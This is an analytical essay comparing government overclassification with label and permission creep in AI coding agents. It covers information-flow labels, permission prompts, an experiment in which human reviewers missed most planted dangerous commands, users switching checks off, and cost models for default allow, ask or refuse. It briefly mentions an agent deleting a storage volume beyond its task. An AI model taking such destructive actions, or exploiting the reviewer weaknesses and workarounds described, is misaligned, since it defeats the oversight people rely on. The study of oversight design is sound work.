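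The formal penalties have since become tougher. Nixon's order provided for a reprimand, Carter's added suspension and dismissal, and Obama's also covers officials who overclassify through negligence. But as of 2011, Goitein and Shapiro found no sign that anyone had ever lost a job or classification authority for overclassifying. Agencies seldom looked for offenders. Of 18 agencies that the Information Security Oversight Office visited in fiscal 2005, seven had no self-inspection programme and seven more never checked their classified documents.

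The two errors also differ in how easily anyone can trace the harm. An official who releases a damaging document may have to answer for it. If needless secrecy keeps a warning from the police, the harm is hard to link to any one official.

Lin adds that classifying costs an office nothing, so offices do too much of it. He proposes charging them by the word. In his example, a Secret word costs 5 units and a Top Secret word 50, so a document with 450 Secret words and 200 Top Secret words costs 12,250 units. An office that spent less than its yearly budget could keep some or all of the difference.

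A high label can even benefit the people who apply it. Some CIA analysts published at the highest classification level because it gave their reports more status. One office routinely added codeword material, which has extra access restrictions, to its reports because a small press would then print them the same day instead of a day or so later.

These accounts span five decades and agree, but they are based on interviews and experience, not on a comparison with an agency that punished both errors. Goitein and Shapiro recommended trying their reforms at one or two agencies first.

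### Labels are easy to apply and hard to remove

In the 1970s the CIA used forms pre-printed with "Secret When Filled In", so payslips and attendance cards became Secret even for employees who worked for the agency openly. If an officer forgot to stamp a document, a secretary did it automatically. Computers later made marking even easier, with drop-down menus that can have a classification level already selected.

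Removing a label takes much more effort than applying one. Staff who think a document is wrongly classified are supposed to challenge it, but the CIA study found that "in practice, this is never done". In fiscal 2010, staff across the government brought 722 formal challenges, while agencies made nearly 77 million classification decisions. Goitein and Shapiro calculate that even if only 10% of those decisions were wrong, staff challenged about one mistake in 10,000. A challenger might have to take the case to the official who made the original decision, and colleagues may resent the challenge.

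Old labels don't reliably expire either. Three years after Clinton set the 25-year deadline, Congress required officials to check many of the older records page by page for nuclear secrets. If a document contains several agencies' information, each agency must review its own. By 2011 the National Archives had a backlog of more than 400 million pages.

There are now too many electronic records to review by hand. According to Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, the Public Interest Declassification Board reported in 2012 that one intelligence agency was accumulating about a petabyte of classified data every 18 months. Reviewing a petabyte by hand in a year would take two million employees.

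### New documents inherit old labels

According to the CIA study, the routine copying of earlier labels, which it called "inherited classification", probably accounted for much of the agency's misclassified material. A classified item that made up 1% of a document could determine the whole document's label.

Marking each paragraph separately limits the spread of restrictive labels, because a later writer can see which paragraphs are not restricted. The CIA had mostly failed to do this, so an analyst who took a harmless paragraph from a Secret report had to treat it as Secret. Even after paraphrasing to remove the sensitive details, the analyst had to keep the label or spend time negotiating with the office that first applied it.

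The CIA study didn't count how many inherited labels were wrong. Derivative decisions far outnumber original ones, but most of them could still be right, because copying a correct label is usually correct.

### Classification guides are vague or unused

In fiscal 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office reviewed nine classification guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, and found all but one deficient. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying information or left too much of the decision to the reader. Two didn't give a classification level for each item, two had problems with the responsible official's name or signature, and one had faulty declassification dates.

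A guide without clear reasons or levels might lead people to classify more, but a missing signature won't. Nine guides are also a tiny sample. Lin reports that a review completed in 2012 covered 3,103 guides, and that agencies cancelled or consolidated 869 of them.

Even a good guide has no effect if employees don't use it. At one agency whose guide met the rules, none of the employees the oversight office interviewed used it or knew it existed. The Public Interest Declassification Board describes a possible remedy at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has put its guide into a searchable online portal for staff.

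### People don't know what they are missing

The CIA left some documents out of its central index because they were so sensitive. An analyst who searched the index would not find them and would have no reason to complain. Members of the public face a similar obstacle because they must describe a record well enough for an agency to find it, which they can hardly do if they have never heard of it.

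Without complaints, officials don't learn which labels are getting in the way. In the CIA study, an ordinary Secret label barely slowed documents down, because nearly everyone at the agency had Top Secret clearance. The additional handling restrictions did more damage, and the agency's computer system recognised about 1,400 combinations of them.

### Cutting the number of classifiers didn't clearly help

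Members of Congress thought there was so much classified paper partly because too many people could classify it. Under pressure from Congress, the government cut the number of authorised classifiers by 96%, from 1.5 million in 1957 to 55,000 in 1971. The CIA study found "little evidence of a corresponding decline in the birth rate of classified paper".

One explanation for the spread of restrictive labels is that people who had lost the authority to classify documents kept choosing the labels. At the end of 1975, the CIA had 1,975 authorised classifiers, but most were busy supervisors who tended to accept whatever label a subordinate had chosen. People could also copy a label from an existing document without having classification authority.

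The evidence is weaker than the size of the cut suggests. Nobody knew how many classified documents existed, so a moderate fall could have gone unnoticed. The committee that oversaw classification claimed reductions of 2% in 1974 and 6% in 1975, but those came after the cut.

The number of authorised classifiers later fell much further, to a record low of 2,362 in fiscal 2011, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). Derivative classification decisions still rose that year.

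### Inherited labels in agent systems

Some agent designs copy labels in much the same way, using information-flow control. The system labels each piece of data, and the label stays with the data wherever the agent uses it. If an agent reads a confidential salary file, then a public web page about tax rates, and writes a summary of the tax rates, the summary gets the salary file's label even if it contains nothing about salaries. The system may then block the agent from emailing the summary outside the company.

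Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give a precise version of the rule. A label is a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people who may read the data and *t* is how far the system trusts it. Combining data labelled (*R*, *t*) with data labelled (*R*′, *t*′) gives:

(*R* ∩ *R*′, min(*t*, *t*′))

If a summary draws on a salary file that only Ana and Ben may read and on a public but untrusted web page, the summary is untrusted and only Ana and Ben may read it. Adding a source can shrink the group of readers or lower the trust level, but it can never expand the group or raise the level.

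Other designs use similar rules. In *SPA* (2026), a step is at least as confidential as its most sensitive input and no more trusted than its least trusted one. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, gives a command's output the labels of all the command's inputs, even inputs that did not affect the output. It also keeps the labels on files after the command ends, so a restriction can carry over into later sessions.

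Designers accept this excess because they can't reliably tell which inputs shaped a model's answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and concludes that, for now, the output has to carry the labels of everything the model read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) mentions a less restrictive approach, which identifies the inputs that mattered and regenerates the answer from only those.

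In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem, which they call "label creep", without a language model. In their main tests, they generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided the calls among several agents and made some of the calls sensitive. They measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

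With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending all communication through a central coordinator raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with letting agents communicate directly. Using more agents or giving the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it, partly because the simulation has no way to remove a label. The simulation also counts every call under a sensitive label as lost usefulness, although a real policy would allow many of them.

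Software can avoid some of this creep far more quickly than a government can declassify a document. In *APPA*, an agent can create a temporary branch of itself to read an untrusted page. The branch may return only an answer in a fixed form, such as a choice from a short list, and the main agent keeps its original label. A person or another authority can also approve a single blocked call without relaxing the label for later ones.

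For now, label creep is mostly a problem for researchers, since Wang and colleagues found no trust or data labelling in any of the 21 production systems they surveyed.

### Users notice when an agent is blocked

The other causes of classification creep are mostly weaker in agent products. The software checks permission rules on every call, so they can't go unread as a classification guide can. Written instructions to the model are more like a classification guide, since they work only if the model follows them.

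The biggest difference is feedback. A user whose agent stops to ask about `npm test` sees the command, loses time and can often prevent the next prompt with one click. In government, the person who needs a document usually can't change its label and may not know the document exists.

Some restrictions on agents are just as hard to notice. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a deny rule for a whole tool removes it from the model's context, so the model never calls it and the user never sees a refusal. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes the same behaviour in OpenCode, another coding agent. The user may just get a slower or clumsier solution, much as the CIA analyst got search results that lacked an unindexed report. Auto mode's silent workarounds have the same effect.

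### Permission creep

Users who can change their own rules tend to loosen them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for June 2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python.
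- 62% had used `bypassPermissions`, which turns off nearly all checks, or had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`.

Both kinds of rule permit almost anything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one in the first case, and about half did in the second.

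Anthropic published these figures to support its switch to auto mode, but they are counts of settings and sessions rather than estimates. They don't measure how much risk users were taking, and some sessions without checks may have run inside containers, as Anthropic recommends. The figures also predate the switch, and auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules while it is on.

**Permissions widen easily because old ones cause no trouble.** Wang and colleagues found that "always allow" clicks and session-wide approvals only widen an agent's scope, and that there is no systematic way to narrow it again. Claude Code keeps saved approvals in a personal settings file that it doesn't share with the team, so colleagues are unlikely to spot one that is too broad.

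Users can often withdraw a permission, but they have little reason to do so before an accident, because withdrawing it brings back the prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that most of the five commercial agents it examined gave users continuing control over permissions, while few of the systems in the research literature let users edit or revoke earlier ones.

Product design can slow the drift. When an OpenCode user chooses "always allow", the program uses a list of about 130 command types to save a fairly narrow permission, such as one for `git commit` instead of all git commands. The user still accumulates permissions, but each one covers fewer commands.

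*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. This should happen only when users notice the mistake, so a deleted database should make them more careful, but an undetected leak should not.

### When to expect each kind of creep

The direction depends largely on whether the person who sets the rules also pays for needless refusals.

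| Who sets the rules | Who loses time when the agent is blocked | Who suffers if the agent does harm | Likely drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user working on private files | The user | The user | Towards permission, until something goes wrong |
| A user working on shared systems | The user | Partly colleagues or customers | Towards permission, with less to stop it |
| A central security team | Other employees | The company, with the team likely to take the blame | Towards restriction |

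Anthropic's figures support the prediction for users, though they don't separate private from shared work. The prediction for security teams rests on the government evidence, because there are no comparable figures on how companies' rules for agents change over time.

A security team has incentives similar to those of a classification official. Its members may lose their jobs if source code leaks, but probably not if a blocked command wastes an engineer's afternoon. The engineer does see the block and can complain, which should limit the spread of restrictive labels, but only if the team has a reason to act on complaints. Lin's idea of charging for classification could also help. A company could estimate the cost of the working time lost to each rule and deduct it from the security team's budget.

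Central rules can also be hard for users to correct. In Claude Code, a rule that denies every command beginning with `aws`, the tool for controlling Amazon's cloud services, also blocks `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. An employee can't make an exception by adding an allow rule, because deny rules take precedence.

Both kinds of creep can happen in the same company. If the security team keeps adding restrictions but lets employees turn off checks, the extra prompts give employees a reason to do so. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Administrators can prevent this by locking the permission mode for everyone, but then the security team can't see which rules people would have switched off.

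## What happens to reviewers when too much is sent to them?

People who have too much to review let more dangerous cases through, fall behind, or do both. Experiments with permission prompts and security warnings show the loss of accuracy, while US declassification records mainly show delay. Asking a person to review unclassified actions by default risks both problems if there are many such actions.

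### One dangerous command per session

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

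The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic's figures also show how often the testers and the classifier agreed.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
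|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, the testers stopped six, or about 5%. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. A person who saw only the few prompts that a classifier was unsure about might do better, but Anthropic didn't test that.

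Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. They approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. If that rate is typical of fresh reviewers, then even with fewer prompts they would catch only about 17% of dangerous commands at best, and a default of asking for approval would still let most dangerous actions through.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic for real work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and people may read prompts more carefully when their own project is at risk. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

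The fall from 17% to 5% is also less certain than the overall result. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If the late commands went mostly to testers who clicked through prompts quickly, part of the fall reflects differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether people become more alert after catching one. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands.

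### Users question plans more than commands

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic earlier reported 93% but doesn't say whether the two samples are comparable. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless. The experiment is better evidence because every planted command had a known right answer.

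Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval before starting work. A plan usually comes once, in ordinary language, when changing course is easy. A permission prompt interrupts work already under way and shows a single command, whose purpose may not be obvious. Wang and colleagues estimate that one request, such as "refactor the authentication module", can produce dozens of these prompts.

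This suggests that permission systems should request approval less often, earlier, and for larger decisions. But people often reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger. Nobody seems to have planted dangerous steps in plans and counted how many users notice them, so the 39% can't be compared with the testers' 13.6%. Approving a plan also doesn't settle how to handle actions the agent adds later. For example, a plan for the PocketOS agent's routine task would not have included deleting a storage volume.

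### Repetition dulls attention

People could get worse at reviewing prompts for at least two reasons. One is habituation, in which a person responds less and less to something that keeps recurring. Another is low prevalence, in which dangerous cases are a small share of what the person sees. Anthropic's experiment can't separate the two, because each extra harmless prompt both adds repetition and makes dangerous ones a smaller share of the total.

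Vance et al. (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, came closer to isolating habituation. They built an Android app store and asked people to download and rate three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the app's permissions. The instructions named four risky ones, such as charging purchases to the user's credit card, and told participants not to download any app that had them. Anyone who ignored this too often might lose course credit.

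In the first days, participants rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those who saw designs that kept changing, some of them animated, rejected 76%.

Rarity can't explain the decline, because more than a third of the warnings listed a risky permission throughout. Participants also still knew which permissions were risky. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the risky ones at 6 out of 7 on average, and about the safe ones at 2. But they may have become less careful because they learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, which isn't quite the same as paying less attention.

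Brain scans give some support to the attention explanation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning.

The decline occurred even though participants saw fewer than five warnings a day, about 70 in all. A coding agent could produce that many permission prompts in an afternoon. Participants' response partly recovered after a day or more without warnings, so spreading prompts out may help.

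The two experiments started at very different levels, 87% for the app store and 17% for the coding testers. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Vance et al. told people exactly what to look for. A system that asks by default about unmapped actions can't easily give reviewers such instructions, because by definition nobody has worked out what is dangerous about those actions.

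### Rare dangers are easier to miss

Psychologists study low prevalence with visual searches, in which people look for a target among other objects. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that resembled airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

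Fleck and Mitroff then ran their own version, in which volunteers looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among toys, fruit, birds and clothes. Some volunteers could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Images with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many people had seen the tool but had already pressed "no" out of habit. When they could correct their answers, they missed no more tools at 2% than at 10%. Permission prompts usually don't offer that chance, because the software runs a command as soon as the user approves it. A delay of a few seconds before destructive commands might catch some of these slips, but the experiment had only ten people per group and didn't involve shell commands.

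The effect also appears when experts do their real jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms with known diagnoses, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work. They spread these over nine months to keep cancers at about 1% of the cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 images in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal screening.

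The sitting also differed from normal work in that the radiologists knew it was a study and that no patient depended on the result. They missed fewer cancers in the sitting, even though knowing this might have made them less careful.

Reviewers may miss a larger share of dangers when those dangers are rarer still. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a phone game in which players search X-ray images of luggage. Players found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. But they were playing for fun, and the rare items may also have been harder to recognise.

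### Why rarity causes misses

A person can miss a target because they can't tell it from a harmless object, or because they want more evidence before they report it. Psychologists measure the two separately. If *H* is the catch rate for targets, *F* is the false positive rate, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then:

sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

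In Fleck and Mitroff's study, the volunteers who couldn't correct their answers caught 90% of the tools when tools were common and raised false alarms on 0.70% of the other images. When tools were rare, they caught 69% and raised false alarms on 0.06%. The formulas give a sensitivity of about 3.7 for both sets of averages, but the threshold rises from 0.6 to 1.4. The volunteers could still distinguish tools from toys about as well when tools were rare, but they needed stronger evidence to say "tool".

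This is the usual pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people need much more evidence before reporting one, but it found no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from other items. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in this threshold, possibly because journals favoured striking results, so the true effect could be smaller than the average.

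A higher threshold for rejecting commands is often sensible. Someone who has approved 500 harmless commands has good reason to think the next one is harmless too, and rejecting fewer commands saves work. But a higher threshold is a mistake when approving one harmful command, such as one that deletes a database, would do far more damage than hundreds of needless rejections.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Permission prompts may have a similar effect, because the user approves a command and immediately sees it work.

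Reviewers can practise spotting dangers they would otherwise rarely see. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that people missed fewer rare targets when they were also shown extra images with known targets, followed by feedback. The benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target in the extra images. A company could similarly send its staff occasional fake prompts, but practice at spotting forced pushes might not help them recognise a leaked token.

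### Doctors override most drug warnings

Hospital software often warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted 7,098 of these warnings at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. Doctors overrode 92% of them.

A doctor who overrides a warning may still follow its advice. The most common reason for overriding, given in 33% of cases, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended. In another 27%, the doctor said they would adjust the dose as recommended. Some may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest, but others probably did what they said. Like the approval rate for permission prompts, the override rate can't show how many dangerous cases people missed.

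Even so, the volume of warnings seems to matter. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a warning with each additional one received during a patient's visit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how false alarms make overriding a habit, so that doctors also dismiss warnings that could prevent harm. The same paper links such software to reductions of up to 81% in hospital medication errors. A system can therefore be useful even if doctors override most of its warnings, as long as they heed the important ones.

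Doctors are much more likely to accept warnings that fit the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings, or 63%. The yearly number of warnings rose from 232 in 2020 to 612 in 2024, but the acceptance rate stayed between 60% and 66%.

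Doctors accepted 40% of these warnings when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and about 96% for other patients, judging by the remaining counts. This selectivity looks like judgment rather than fatigue, since a patient who has already tolerated the drug is probably at less risk.

This suggests that the reason for a permission prompt matters, as well as the number of prompts. "This command deletes a volume that three other services use" gives the user a specific consequence to judge, but when a prompt appears because the default is to ask, the only reason it can include is often that no rule covers the command.

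### Declassification reviewers fall behind

People who review classified government documents also receive a large volume of mostly harmless material, but the records of their work measure delay much better than accuracy. According to ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), more than 1,200 appeals were waiting for the government's classification appeals panel in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline for answering the requester.

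The panel ruled on 33 documents in fiscal 2024. At that pace, it would need about 36 years to clear the queue, even if each appeal concerned only one document. ISOO now plans to look for decisions that can settle several appeals at once, and the panel may send neglected cases back to the agencies.

Agencies reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time employees working mainly on declassification in fiscal 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. The largest groups were:

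- 539 on requests under the Freedom of Information Act
- 390 on old records approaching their automatic release date
- 97 on requests to declassify particular documents

If those 390 people had to review as many pages of old records as agencies did in fiscal 2017, each would have about 213,000 pages a year, or roughly two a minute. This is only a rough estimate of their workload, since the page and staff counts are from different years. It also doesn't measure how many mistakes they make. A backlog is not evidence of lost accuracy, since reviewers may be slow because they are careful.

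A backlog can protect the accuracy of declassification reviews, because a reviewer with too much to read can let documents wait, and they stay secret in the meantime. An AI agent's user loses time to every prompt, and may instead approve actions without reading the requests.

### A second look for nuclear secrets

From 1999, the Department of Energy rechecked files that other agencies had already opened to the public, looking for nuclear secrets that their reviewers had missed. Aftergood (2006), in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*, quotes figures from William Burr of the National Security Archive. The department had examined 204 million pages for nearly $22 million and found 2,766 documents containing secrets, or almost $8,000 per document.

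Burr's figure of about $3,300 per page withdrawn implies that the department withdrew roughly 6,700 pages, or one in every 30,000 it examined. Secrets were therefore far rarer than the targets in almost any laboratory search. The department spent about 11 cents a page (Burr says 9), so a reviewer who cost $50 an hour would have had to review a page every eight seconds. Reviewers presumably skimmed most of the material.

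The Department of Energy's reports to Congress show how much the finds varied. The 2001 report, another from the programme's early years, and the *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data* (2007) come from the department itself. *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info* (Aftergood, 2006) summarises the first of the two 2006 reports.

| Report | Pages examined | Pages with nuclear secrets | Finds per million pages |
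|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 28 million | 60 | 2 |
| Another early report | 1.28 million | 574 | 450 |
| January 2006 | 150,000 | 115 | 770 |
| August 2006 | 465,000 | 736 | 1,580 |
| May 2007 | 4.03 million | 1,193 | 300 |

These differences probably depend mostly on which files the department examined. They don't show whether the original reviewers became more or less accurate, or how many secrets the second reviewers missed. Measuring the misses would require planting known secrets among the pages, as Evans and colleagues did with cancers.

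The finds prove that the original reviewers made mistakes, but not that too much work caused them. In the 2007 report, 307 of the 515 documents had incorrect markings, which the department thought might have contributed to their release. It also believed training was reducing the error rate. Both explanations have more to do with reviewers' knowledge than with fatigue.

Bill Richardson, then Energy Secretary, told Congress that during these audits his staff had caught about 2,250 documents that other agencies had wrongly declassified but not yet released.

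People disagree about how useful the second review was. In early 2006, reviewers most often found the locations of old weapons depots, and Burr thought better guidelines would have let the department concentrate on truly sensitive information. The department argued that old bomb designs are especially valuable to a country building its first weapon because they are simpler.

### How a longer queue can catch less

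Suppose a company's employees answer 100 permission prompts, 10 of which are for dangerous actions. Another 900 unmapped actions run without review, and one of them is dangerous. The company then changes its default from allow to ask, so the same employees review all 1,000 actions. The catch rates below come from Anthropic's experiment and are only illustrative.

| | Default-allow | Ask |
|---|---|---|
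| Prompts | 100 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous actions among them | 10 | 11 |
| Catch rate | 17% | 5% |
| Expected catches | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| Dangerous actions that run | 9.3 | 10.45 |

The employees answer ten times as many prompts and catch about a third as many dangerous actions. Asking them about unmapped actions gives them a small chance of stopping the one that is dangerous, but makes them more likely to miss the ten dangerous actions they were already reviewing.

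The result depends on how far the catch rate falls. If the original queue holds *D* dangerous actions and the new prompts add *d* more, asking catches more in total only if:

new catch rate > old catch rate × *D* / (*D* + *d*)

Here the new catch rate would have to stay above 17% × 10/11, or about 15.5%. Assuming a fall to 5% may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic found that rate only after 50 or more prompts in one session. Suppose instead that ten employees answer 100 prompts each, catching 17% of dangerous actions in the first half and 5% in the second. They would average 11% and catch about 1.2 dangerous actions, still fewer than before.

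The result also depends on how many of the unmapped actions are dangerous. At a 5% catch rate, asking would catch more in total only if more than 24 of the 900 were dangerous.

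## How much does a conservative default cost?

Nobody has measured what a conservative default costs for AI agents, but a simple model shows what the cost depends on. With one set of illustrative figures, refusing 1,000 unmapped actions costs about $4,000, asking about them costs $9,000 to $10,000, and allowing them costs $10,000. Modest changes to the figures can reverse that order. The figures for how often unmapped actions do harm and how much a needless refusal costs are especially uncertain.

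### The model

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of unmapped actions that are harmful | 0.2% |
| *H* | Loss when a harmful action runs | $5,000 |
| *B* | Loss when the system blocks a harmless action | $4 |
| *r* | Cost of one review | $0.50 |
| *c* | Catch rate of the reviewers | 13.6% or 5% |

If the system allows unmapped actions, every harmful one runs, and the average cost per action is *pH*. If it refuses them, no harm occurs, but all the harmless work stops, which costs (1 − *p*)*B*. If it asks a reviewer, every action needs a review, and the harmful actions that reviewers miss still run. That costs *r* + *p*(1 − *c*)*H*, assuming reviewers reject nothing harmless.

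Refusing is cheaper than allowing when (1 − *p*)*B* is less than *pH*. Solving for *p* gives the first threshold:

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Asking is cheaper than allowing when a review costs less than the harm it prevents on average, which is *pcH*. That gives the second:

*c* > *r* / (*pH*)

With the example's values, 1,000 unmapped actions include two harmful ones and 998 harmless ones.

| Default | Calculation | Cost |
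|---|---|---|
| Allow | 2 × $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Refuse | 998 × $4 | $3,992 |
| Ask, catching 13.6% | 1,000 × $0.50 + 2 × 86.4% × $5,000 | $9,140 |
| Ask, catching 5% | 1,000 × $0.50 + 2 × 95% × $5,000 | $10,000 |

If reviewers catch 5% of harmful actions, the company spends $500 on reviews to prevent $500 of harm, so asking is no better than allowing. Reviewers would have to catch about 65% for asking to do as well as refusing.

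The dollar figures and *p* are invented. At $90 an hour, $0.50 is 20 seconds of a person's time and $4 is a little under three minutes. The catch rates are real, but they come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. The calculation also assumes that reviewers never reject a harmless action, but this matters little. Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts, and even if every rejection were a mistake, this would add only about $120.

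In standard decision theory, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies this rule to robots that take instructions from people. It assigns a loss of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 to refusing a clear one, 1 to asking about a clear one, and 2 to asking about an unsafe one. With these losses, if an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out when the chance that it is unsafe is below about 5%, refuse when the chance is above 60%, and ask in between.

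Asking does well in that range because the penalty for asking about an unsafe instruction is only 2, which implies that people seldom insist on the instruction once asked. If people stopped only 13.6% of unsafe instructions, the penalty would be about 18.3, which is 1 for the question plus 86.4% of the 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction. Asking would then not be the best choice at any probability.

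*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule, which is to review everything if the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and nothing otherwise. The second threshold gives the same rule if reviewers catch everything. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the expected harm must be more than seven times the cost of a review to justify reviewing.

The rule also changes if errors build on one another, as when an agent writes more code on top of a faulty database change. In an example from the same work, the harm per action is only a third of the review cost, but reviewing about a fifth of actions is still better than reviewing none.

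### Where the ranking flips

The next table changes one value at a time and leaves the others as they were, with reviewers catching 13.6%.

| Change | Allow | Ask | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $9,140 | $3,992 | Refuse |
| *p* = 0.01% | $500 | $932 | $4,000 | Allow |
| *p* = 1% | $50,000 | $43,700 | $3,960 | Refuse |
| *H* = $500 | $1,000 | $1,364 | $3,992 | Allow |
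| *H* = $100,000 | $200,000 | $173,300 | $3,992 | Refuse |
| *B* = $1 | $10,000 | $9,140 | $998 | Refuse |
| *B* = $20 | $10,000 | $9,140 | $19,960 | Ask |

Allowing becomes cheaper than refusing if *p* falls below 0.08% (about one action in 1,250), *H* falls below about $2,000, or *B* rises above about $10. At $90 an hour, $10 is less than seven minutes of the user's time, so the cheaper choice can depend on whether a needless refusal takes the user three minutes or seven.

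Asking is seldom the cheapest option with reviewers this weak. If only *p* varies, asking wins between 0.074% and 0.081%, and at a 5% catch rate it never wins. More generally, there is some harm rate at which asking is cheapest only if:

*r* < *cBH* / (*B* + *H*)

When *H* is much larger than *B*, the right-hand side is close to *cB*. In the example, it is about 20 cents at a 5% catch rate and about 54 cents at 13.6%, which is barely more than the 50-cent review. Asking therefore makes most sense when a refusal would hold up valuable work, or when reviewers are much better than Anthropic's testers were.

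### Users who switch the checks off

The figure of $3,992 assumes that users put up with refusals. If a quarter of them switch the checks off instead, and their actions are like everyone else's, a quarter of the unmapped actions run without review:

75% × $3,992 + 25% × $10,000 = $5,494

In June 2026, a quarter of Claude Code sessions began with nearly all checks off. Those users were mostly avoiding prompts, though, and outright refusals might lead more or fewer users to turn checks off.

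The share of sessions in which people approve everything automatically seems to grow with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that it was about 20% among people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times and more than 40% among those with around 750 sessions. In the model, increasing the share from 20% to 40% raises the cost of refusing from $5,194 to $6,395.

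Experienced users still supervised Claude, interrupting it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. An interruption can stop an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it would probably come too late to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.

On these assumptions, refusing unmapped actions can never cost more than allowing them, because at worst everyone switches the checks off. But refusing can cost more if switching off the checks also disables the rules for known dangers. One extra $5,000 loss would then raise the cost from $5,494 to $10,494, more than if the system had allowed unmapped actions from the start. A product that keeps its deny rules in force when users skip the prompts, as Claude Code does, avoids much of this risk.

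### Losses too rare to average

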